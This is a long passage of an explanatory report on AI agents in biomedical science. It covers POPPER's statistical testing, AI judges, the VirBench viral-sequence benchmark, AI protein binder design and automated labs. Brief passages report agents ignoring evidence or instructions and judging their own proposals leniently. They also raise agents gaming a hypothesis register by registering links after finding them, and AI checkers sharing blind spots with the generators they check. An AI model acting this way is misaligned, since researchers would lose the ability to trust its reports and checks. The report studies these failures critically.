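POPPER's false-positive rate stayed below the 10% limit, but it missed about four in ten true hypotheses. On a third set, with 86 hypotheses from biology, economics and other fields, its false-positive rate was 10.3% and it detected 63.8% of true hypotheses. Without the relevance checker, false positives more than tripled in both biological sets. The error rate therefore depends on a language model's judgement as well as on mathematics. The checker was slightly more generous than human raters, rating about 85%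 of a sample of tests as strongly relevant, compared with their 77%.

POPPER's results also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, it accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The main results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is also old, so current models should design and run better tests.

Shuffled data are an easy test, however, because shuffling removes misleading correlations along with real ones. In real data, an immune gene named in a false hypothesis would still be correlated with dozens of other genes. POPPER's false-positive rate on real data is probably higher than 8%, but nobody has measured it.

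Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians took the same kind of test, on nine true and nine false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The group and POPPER both detected six true hypotheses. One side accepted one false hypothesis and the other accepted two. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

Six out of nine is compatible with a true detection rate from 30% to 93%, so the comparison can't show that POPPER is as good as a specialist. Two of the nine participants called themselves beginners at analysing genetic data. The participants were also not allowed to look up the hypothesis, which most scientists would do first. The speed advantage is more convincing because it is so large.

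Huang and colleagues also studied 128 of POPPER's failures. The agents misread a p-value in 36% of them and chose an ineffective test in 28%. Only one failure involved made-up information. In a typical case, the design agent proposed a sound test of whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The second agent instead tested whether variants affect RAB39A's own activity in one type of white blood cell, and got a highly significant result that had nothing to do with interleukin-2.

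### What a pass is worth

Huang and colleagues warn against treating every accepted hypothesis as true, because the chance that it is true depends on its prior probability as well as the error rate. With the interleukin-2 rates from the table, an accepted hypothesis has a 44% chance of being true if the prior is 10%, and a 7% chance if the prior is 1%.

POPPER could be very useful to a laboratory even if only 7% of the hypotheses it passes are true. If 1% of an agent's 100 weekly hypotheses are true, POPPER would pass about nine of them. A positive result in the laboratory would then have a 53% chance of being true, up from 14% without the filter, as long as POPPER and the laboratory make unrelated mistakes. POPPER would take some computing time and miss 42% of the true hypotheses. Its value depends mostly on its false-positive rate on real hypotheses, which nobody has measured. If that rate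 were 30%, the 53% would fall to 24%.

Teams that check many hypotheses at once could use a stricter rule, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg correction that works with e-values. To accept ten of 100 hypotheses with a false discovery rate of 10%, a team would need an e-value of at least 100 for each of the ten. POPPER normally stops testing at 10, so it would have to run more tests on each hypothesis. Huang and colleagues suggest this approach but have not tried it.

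All of POPPER's published tests reanalysed existing data. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that this is not enough, and that agents should also design experiments that could distinguish a hypothesis from its rivals. It adds that agents have made it so easy to try to refute a finding that researchers have less excuse for not trying. That seems right for claims based on data. A few hours of reanalysis aimed at refuting them could have stopped many of the formulaic health-survey papers. For claims about what happens in a cell, someone still has to run the experiment, and automated laboratories can do only some of that work.

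### AI reviewers and the ideas they let through

Other systems judge a hypothesis or a paper by reading it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared such judgements with those of 6,749 scientists. Each scientist rated hypotheses that AI had generated from their own recent preprint, mostly in biology or medicine. Three AI judges then rated hypotheses on the same scales. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

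The AI judges gave most ideas scores slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped. One judge, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web, had to pick which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated more likely to be true. It was right 55% of the time, little better than chance. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings was right 67% of the time in biology.

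The scientists' ratings are also imperfect, because the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own. A model trained on those ratings will probably learn to do the same. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) notes that AI judges already tend to favour conventional ideas and discard new ones. An AI judge can therefore be too lenient overall and still reject the most original hypotheses.

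An AI agent can be lenient when judging its own proposals, as an experiment with diabetes research shows. In *BioVerge*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built an agent that proposes a link between two things, such as a chemical and a disease, scores the proposal out of 100, and tries again if the score is too low. It stopped after about one round whether the pass mark was 30 or 90. The researchers suspect the agent was overconfident because the judging step had access to all the reasoning behind the proposal. When they gave the judge a separate memory, the agent ran for four to eight rounds.

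More criticism did not produce better hypotheses. With a pass mark of 50, the agent with shared memory proposed the same type of link as later published research for 38% of the questions, compared with 26% for the agent with separate memories. The separate judge often gave vague criticisms, such as "insufficient evidence". The experiment is weak evidence that self-evaluation helps. Yang and colleagues conclude that it does because the agent scored only 34% without it, but 38% was the best result from four pass marks, and the other three gave 31% to 34%. The experiment also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have long overtaken.

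Agents that run whole investigations often ignore evidence. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief in response to a refutation in only 26%.

AI judges do much better on narrow questions. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), they decided questions such as whether a formula matched a published one, and agreed with five human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This is a good reason to use AI to check references, units and arithmetic before trusting it to judge whether an idea is true. According to Buntz's *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Science, released in June 2026, includes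 a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations. Buntz doesn't say how many mistakes it catches.

Software that looks for errors in papers must also avoid false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of papers contain a serious error, and that a program flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 papers, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95, and a person would have to check all 135. It would also miss ten flawed papers, which editors might then trust more than before. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of work up to June 2026, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that even leading models miss hidden errors, and that AI reviews can be coherent yet lenient or easy to manipulate.

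### Rerunning published analyses

Agents seem well suited to reproducing analyses because the instructions are already written and the answer is known. They could rerun thousands of analyses that no journal has time to check, but how well they do this is unclear. Bisht and colleagues cite evidence that agents' results on two similar tests of reproduction, CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench, contradict each other, so a good score on either doesn't reliably predict how an agent would handle a new paper.

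Missing material is a more basic obstacle. The cancer replication project could not get the original data for 68% of its experiments, and faster analysis would not have solved that. Research by AI agents should be easier to reproduce, since the computer can record every step. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, mostly for computer science, and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or records needed to repeat a run.

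Even a successful rerun does not test whether the analysis was the right one. An agent that reran the original code for the tumour-microbe paper would have found the same shrimp virus in the same cancers. Gihawi and colleagues exposed the error by adding the human genome to the database. Agents would be more useful as checkers if they varied the analysis, for example by changing the reference database or the normalisation, and reported which conclusions still held. This takes more judgement than a rerun, but far less time than an experiment.

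### Preventing errors: the viral-sequence benchmark

Some errors are easier to prevent than to detect. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents retrieve virus sequences from NCBI Virus, a public portal researchers use to track outbreaks and design diagnostic tests. Most of the team work at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany or the Broad Institute in the United States, and one works at Anthropic. Their benchmark, VirBench, has 120 requests covering 40 pathogens. The team determined the correct number of records for each request by searching the portal's website by hand.

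One request was for Ebola sequences from people in Africa in the first half of 2014, with some limits on length and quality. The correct number was 266. Laura Luebbert, a senior member of the team, writes that Claude Sonnet 4 found 106, then 15, then 5 when given the same prompt three times.

The team then used each set to estimate when the viruses last shared a common ancestor, which indicates when the outbreak began. The full set gave January 2014, in line with earlier research. One of the two smallest sets gave 1922, which any virologist would reject. The set of 106 gave April 2014 because it contained no sequences from Guinea. This error is more dangerous, since the date looks reasonable.

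The agents usually understood the request but couldn't carry it out reliably. The portal's website has filters that its programming interfaces lack. Large downloads arrive in batches of up to 1,000 records, so some agents stopped partway through. Records can also be inconsistent. One influenza sequence from Korea has an empty location field and "Asia" as its region, and Korea appears only in the virus's name.

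Nasri and colleagues wrote a program, gget virus, that handles these problems the same way every time, and then told the agents to use it.

| Agent | Correct without gget virus | Correct with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

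Most of the remaining errors came from agents that filtered the program's correct output again incorrectly, or ignored the instruction to use the program. The benchmark counts an answer as correct if it matches the website, and the team designed gget virus to imitate the website, so the scores don't show whether the website finds every relevant record.

Checking whether repeated runs agree can miss errors. Without the program, GPT-5.5 gave almost exactly the same answers each time, yet about 9% of them were wrong. Someone who ran it three times and checked for agreement would have accepted nearly all of those errors.

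Luebbert acknowledges that better models may soon make such tools unnecessary for accuracy, and the results in the table suggest the same. Fixed code would still be cheaper to run and much easier to check. A person can test gget virus once and then rely on it for thousands of requests, but an agent that invents a new method for each request needs checking every time. The approach works only for steps with one right answer, which excludes deciding which sequences a study needs.

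### A public register of AI hypotheses

Bisht and colleagues propose that AI research systems enter every hypothesis in a public register before running a simulation or automated experiment. Human researchers often see preregistration as extra work, but an agent could do it with one automatic message. The register would also record failures, which could help later systems avoid repeating them.

Its greatest benefit would be a count of the tests run, which Suchak and colleagues lacked when they corrected the published links with depression for multiple testing. It might also counteract the decline in reports of no effect that Bao and colleagues found in medicine and social science after ChatGPT's release, in a study of 39 million papers.

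A register would work best for new experiments. For open data such as NHANES, it would have the same weakness as preregistration, because an agent could register a link after finding it. Bisht and colleagues say evading the register would be a deliberate breach of scientific integrity, but paper mills already commit worse breaches. Organisers could require agents to deposit a complete record of each run, which is harder to fake than a single entry, or accept only tests on data the agent could not have seen.

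Volume is another problem. If 1,000 agents each produced 100 hypotheses a week, the register would gain 5.2 million entries a year. Nobody would read them, and a multiple-testing correction that counted them all would be too strict for almost any result to pass. The register would need to separate tested hypotheses from untested ones and group the tests by question.

Companies and academic teams would also hesitate to publish their best ideas in advance, especially after the dispute over ART. Sealed entries, which stay private for a year or two but carry a public date, would largely solve this and could help settle arguments over who was first.

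Bisht and colleagues admit that getting everyone to take part would be hard. Clinical trial registers became standard only after leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials. Journals and funders could likewise require AI-generated findings to be registered. A small pilot with one funder and one type of experiment would show whether the entries are honest and useful.

### Do the checker and the generator share blind spots?

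The main objection to all this software is that an AI checker may make the same mistakes as the AI that produced the finding. If a hypothesis accepted by POPPER had a 7% chance of being true, acceptance by a second, equally accurate system would raise that chance to 34%, provided the two systems' errors were unrelated. The chance would stay at 7% if the second system always repeated POPPER's mistakes.

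Several studies suggest substantial overlap between AI models. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four companies to propose new hypotheses based on 52 biology papers. On a scale where 1 means identical, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.76 for repeated answers from the same model. Asking ten models instead of one increased the number of distinct ideas only from 2.6 to 3.1. Bao and colleagues found more variety among models that reason at length before they answer, but no sign that models from the same company are more alike. Switching to another company's model may therefore add less independence than people expect.

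AI judges also agree with each other more than with scientists. In *HypoKG* (2026), two AI judges scored 13,200 biomedical hypotheses. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.776, more than twice the highest figure Bao and colleagues found between AI judges and scientists. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different hypotheses and scales. The HypoKG judges agreed least on whether a claim went beyond its evidence, which was also Kosmos's weak point.

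None of this proves that checkers miss the same errors that generators make. Two judges can agree because both are right, and two models can propose similar ideas because the ideas are good. A direct test would be to collect false hypotheses from several models, have checkers built on each model assess them all, and see whether each checker misses its own model's mistakes more often than other models' mistakes. Until someone publishes such a test for biomedical findings, researchers can only guess how large the problem is.

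Shared errors matter more as the number of checks grows. In a simulation by Bao and colleagues, each study's result is the sum of the true effect, a bias shared by all the studies, and an error specific to that study. Averaging many studies removes most of the separate errors but none of the shared bias. By a standard formula, 100 checks whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are only about as informative as three independent checks.

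The best protection is a check that relies on something other than a model's judgment. POPPER is safer than an AI reviewer because its p-values come from data, though a language model still judges which tests are relevant. If the generator and that model both treat genes being active together as proof that they regulate each other, POPPER will accept the mistake with a high e-value. An experiment that switches ZAP70 off and measures interleukin-2 would not depend on that assumption.

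## Automated laboratories and protein-binding tests: where physical checking can be made faster

Laboratories can already run some physical tests by the thousand, including tests of whether one protein binds to another. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reported that Claude had designed small proteins to bind 15 targets, and that two outside companies had found working binders for 14 of them.

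### How Claude designed the proteins

Many drugs work by binding to a protein and blocking it. Designing a new binder has usually taken specialists weeks or months per target. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, designed binders in sessions of 24 or 48 hours. Anthropic chose the targets, paid for the computing and wrote about 16,000 words of instructions for running such a project, but left the decisions about individual designs to Claude.

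Claude read about each target and chose a patch of its surface to bind. It then used open-source programs to generate protein backbones that fit the patch, and others to choose amino acids that should fold into each backbone. Three structure-prediction programs modelled each protein together with its target and gave a confidence score for the contact between them. Claude altered the strongest candidates, scored them again and produced a ranked list of 30 designs per target. Anthropic ordered all of them without changes, plus 30 extra designs for one target.

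In total, there were 1,440 designs for 16 targets. One target, the mature form of GDF-8, a protein that limits muscle growth, clumped together and stuck to the sensors at both companies, so its 120 designs gave no usable result. That left 1,320 designs for 15 targets.

| Sessions | Ordered | Usable | Binders | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 14 targets at once | 420 | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
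| Mythos Preview, 14 targets at once | 420 | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 480 | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, one target at a time (three targets) | 120 | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |
| Total | 1,440 | 1,320 | 354 | 26.8% |

The announcement's range of 22% to 35% leaves out the last set of sessions, which covered only two usable targets. Near-duplicate designs did not inflate the overall rate. When Shanehsazzadeh counted only the best-ranked design from each backbone, 200 of 809 (25%) bound.

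Anthropic says a hit rate of 10% to 15% is typical for such projects. That comparison probably favors Claude, because researchers have studied most of these targets heavily, and Claude's reading list included results from four earlier design competitions. A fairer comparison is with the entrants in competitions that one of the testing companies had run on six of the targets. Claude's hit rate was clearly higher than theirs on four targets and about the same on the other two. Nobody tested human experts with the same tools and budget.

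### Three weeks to test a thousand proteins

Both companies mainly used surface plasmon resonance, an optical method that detects molecules as they attach to a sensor. Adaptyv Bio, in Switzerland, made each protein without living cells, fixed it to the sensor and passed the target over it at five concentrations, for five minutes each. Twist Bioscience, in California, made the proteins in human cells and used six concentrations. If a protein binds, the signal rises with the target's concentration and usually falls when the target washes away.

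The measurements also give the strength of binding, as a dissociation constant or K_D:

share of binding sites occupied = concentration ÷ (concentration + K_D)

A smaller K_D means tighter binding. Claude's best design for binding RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, had a K_D of 3.9 nanomolar. The winner of an earlier competition measured 45 nanomolar on the same plate. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, Claude's protein would occupy its target 72% of the time and the winner 18%. Further measurements of Claude's design brought its combined K_D to 7.0 nanomolar, so it still leads, but by less than the first measurement suggested.

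Neither company knew which model had designed a protein or how Claude had ranked it. Although the test is simple, the companies disagreed on 136 of the 1,235 designs that both measured, or 11%. Anthropic settled these disagreements mostly by a fixed rule, which it wrote after both sets of results were in. It has published the data so that others can apply a different rule.

Twist Bioscience's *Anthropic designed. Twist delivered* reports that the company returned data for 1,260 designs less than 21 days after receiving the sequences. The company did not test the 60 designs against the inactive form of GDF-8. Testing took up to ten times as long as a 48-hour design session, but far less time than the 197 weeks that an average replication study took in the cancer project. The company measured at least 60 proteins a day.

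Claude's confidence scores could not have replaced laboratory tests. Its 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, scored almost as well as its 90 designs for VEGF-A, a growth factor, but none of the MBP designs bound, while 54 of the VEGF-A designs did. The scores were more useful for ranking designs against the same target. Across the three main sets of sessions, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all designs. If the companies had tested only the 41 top-ranked designs instead of all 1,230, they would still have found binders for 12 of the 14 targets.

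### What binding leaves untested

Shanehsazzadeh says the study's main limitation is that it has no evidence beyond binding. Nobody has tested what the proteins do to their targets or determined their structures, so exactly where each one attaches is still a prediction.

Twelve of Claude's 150 designs bound TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation and is the target of Humira and other successful drugs. Several expert groups had found no designs that bound it. A useful drug would also have to stop TNFα from activating its receptor. Testing whether any of the 12 does this would require an experiment on cells.

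Safety is almost entirely untested. Five of Twist's plates included one unrelated protein to check whether the designs also stuck to it, but a drug is exposed to thousands of proteins in the body. Animal tests could reveal some of the harm, but they usually require a binder that also works on the animal's version of the target. Twist tested 233 binders on the mouse version, and 130 bound it.

According to Adaptyv, developers who want to turn a protein into a drug still have to show that it is stable and can be manufactured, has the intended effect in cells and in more realistic tissue models, and is safe and effective in living bodies. Human trials alone take years. Anthropic adds that small binders of this type are not a standard form of drug. The 27% hit rate is therefore the pass rate for an early and relatively easy check.

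### Eve's experiments on yeast

Claude designed its proteins once and did not receive the test results to improve them. Ross King, in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for one that chooses its experiments, runs them, and uses the results to choose the next ones. He helped build two early examples. Adam studied yeast genes, and Eve searched for drugs. According to *Genesis* (2024), Eve's most significant finding was that triclosan, an ingredient in some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites.

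Eve is now at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues connected Eve to language models and used it to study how nutrients change yeast's resistance to chemical stress (*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, June 2026).

The system started with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. Software searched them for logical patterns and linked those patterns to measurements of amino acids in yeast cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that extra arginine would help yeast survive lithium. The system picked the highest-ranked hypothesis for each of several amino acids. One language-model agent drafted experiments, a second chose the best draft, and a third turned it into a file the laboratory's software could use.

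Robots mixed the ingredients, grew the yeast for 20 hours, recorded its growth and prepared samples for chemical analysis. Each experiment included a second amino acid as a control, to show whether any effect was specific to the first. The software then analysed the data and stored the results, including failures.

| Substance added | Source of stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect |
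|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | caffeine | lower | lower |
| Glutamate | spermine | lower | lower |
| Glutamate | formic acid | lower | higher |
| Glutamine | acetic acid | higher | lower |
| Lysine | concentrated sugar | lower | higher |
| Arginine | lithium | higher | none clear |
| Proline | lactic acid | higher | none clear |
| Aminoadipate | formic acid | higher | higher |
| Proline (stored data) | formic acid | lower | none clear |

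Tests of six of the nine hypotheses showed a clear effect, but only three of those effects went in the predicted direction, as many as one would expect from guessing. The sample is tiny and the language model was a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so little can be inferred about current systems, but the results do show why the experiments were necessary. The controls also mattered, because glutamate seemed to protect yeast from formic acid, but the control amino acid protected it far more.

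The aminoadipate result is the best evidence that the loop can work. The system analysed the chemical data from the first formic acid experiment, predicted that aminoadipate would help, and tested it. Yeast grew about 7% more for each unit of concentration than expected from the separate effects of the two substances. Brunnsåker and colleagues report that nobody had shown this effect before. But both substances are highly toxic to yeast on their own, which makes the combination harder to interpret.

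People still prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates between machines, carried data between unconnected computers, and checked each plan for safety. In Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, King says human scientists are still essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider meaning of results.

Eve tested only eight of its 1,933 hypotheses, seven with new experiments and one against data it already had. This count excludes the aminoadipate hypothesis, which the system derived later from the results of an experiment. Each hypothesis needs its own plate, so testing all 1,933 one after another would take about 4.4 years of growing time. Stored data can replace some of these experiments, as they did for the last hypothesis in the table.

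### Costs, breakdowns and experiments that robots can't run

James Zou of Stanford told Hall that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Researchers can avoid buying one by sending samples or designs to a company. Adaptyv, which sells laboratory tests, estimates that a small protein-design project now takes a few weeks and costs a couple of thousand dollars, including AI, computing and testing. Anthropic spent much more. Its budgets for specialised computing totalled about $290,000, or roughly $200 per design, before either company had made a protein.

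Automated laboratories also break down. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials overnight. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, work stops, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely. The laboratory still works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

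No general failure rate for automated biology laboratories seems to be available, but the protein study gives some idea. Adaptyv could not produce 61 of the 1,296 proteins for which it returned a result, and the problem with GDF-8 spoiled 8% of the whole order. An experiment can also run smoothly without testing the intended idea. In three of Eve's experiments, adding an amino acid did not clearly raise that amino acid's level inside the cells, so the yeast's response provided little evidence of what a higher level would do.

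Working robots don't guarantee a sound conclusion. In 2023, the A-Lab's team reported dozens of new materials in Nature. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later corrected the paper.

The largest limit on automated laboratories is the range of experiments they can run. Zou says automation works mostly for some kinds of chemistry and becomes much harder with animals. Eve and the binding tests show that it also works for yeast and isolated proteins, where each sample fits in a tiny well and a machine can treat every well the same way. Animals need housing, daily care and handling, and a tumour or a scarred liver can take weeks or months to develop.

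Even for simple experiments, someone has to turn an idea into exact instructions. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) lists what a laboratory's machines need, including samples, chemicals, settings, device movements, quality checks and rules for handling unexpected results. Writing these instructions is worthwhile if a laboratory repeats the same assay a thousand times, but a skilled technician may well be faster for a one-off experiment.

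### Learning from slow and noisy tests

AI systems have improved fastest where they could check their answers quickly. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) points out that for protein folding, the game of Go and competition mathematics, feedback took less than a second. At one second per answer, a system could check a million answers in 12 days. Eve's experiments take 20 hours each, so checking a million answers one at a time would take about 2,300 years, and checking a thousand would take 2.3 years.

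*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and four colleagues, 2026) argues that biomedical AI must learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. Each test is slow and costly, and its result answers only part of the question.

A positive result is weaker evidence when the test is noisy, as the formula from the first section shows. If a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, one positive result from a good test (80% power, 5% false positives) raises that to 64%. One from a noisier test (60% power, 20% false positives) raises it only to 25%. If the noisier test's errors are independent between runs, a second positive result raises the chance to 50% and a third to 75%. A laboratory can do all three runs at the same time, so the repeats need not add months, but they triple the number of experiments.

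Zitnik proposes that AI keep reviewing its hypotheses as results accumulate and record which hypothesis each result tests, while scientists decide which experiments to run. That division of labour seems sensible for now. A result that takes six months may arrive after developers have replaced the model that proposed the experiment, and the new model can use the result only if someone recorded what the experiment was meant to test.

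Recent evidence also supports leaving the choice of experiment to people. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. The criteria reflect what each laboratory actually decided, so an agent that proposed a better experiment could lose marks.

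Owkin's *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026) reports that agents that received results round by round found 166% to 185% more of the genes they were looking for than random selection did. Owkin was testing its own approach, and the comparison with random selection doesn't show how much the agents learned from the results and how much they already knew. Outside confirmation is also rare. Ding and colleagues identified nine closed-loop systems, and physical experiments had externally validated the loop in only one, a materials laboratory that predates today's language models.

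### More tests a year, but no sooner

Running tests in parallel produces more results, but each result takes just as long to arrive. The table assumes the laboratory is never idle. The last column shows how long five rounds take if the results of each round determine what is tested in the next.

| Test | Results per year, one at a time | Results per year, 100 at a time | Five successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
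| Yeast growth (20 hours) | 438 | 43,800 | 4 days |
| Protein binding (21 days) | 17 | 1,740 | 15 weeks |
| Animal study (6 months) | 2 | 200 | 2.5 years |

With a hundred times the space and staff, a laboratory could finish 200 animal studies a year instead of two. Each study would still take six months, so five successive rounds would still take two and a half years. Testing more ideas in each round might reduce the number of rounds needed, but only if the laboratory had good alternatives to test. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing ideas in stages, starting with simulations and small studies, so that fewer weak ideas reach the slow tests.

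AI can shorten the desk work around a test. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files used to check a chemical sample's identity and purity. Claude took 23 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the contract laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, mostly because other work came in between. This was a single routine sample, and Claude overstated one result before its own check caught the mistake. If such analyses prove reliable, they could save days on a week-long test, but saving four days on a six-month animal study would shorten it by only about 2%.

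Governments are paying for some of this infrastructure. British and Swedish research councils and a private Swedish foundation helped to fund the Eve study. The US Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory runs the A-Lab with the University of California. The laboratory's computing centre is building a supercomputer, Doudna, partly to connect AI tools with scientific instruments across the department. A supercomputer speeds up design and analysis but doesn't add room to grow cells or keep animals. NIH's proposed replication centres would have added that kind of capacity, but its advisers deferred the plan in May.

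Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect physical testing to stay expensive without major investment in infrastructure, and they want more laboratories to offer experiments that AI agents can order. Companies already sell binding tests this way and have good reason to expand as demand grows. Public money would probably do more good funding slower work that few customers will pay for, such as repeating another team's animal study.
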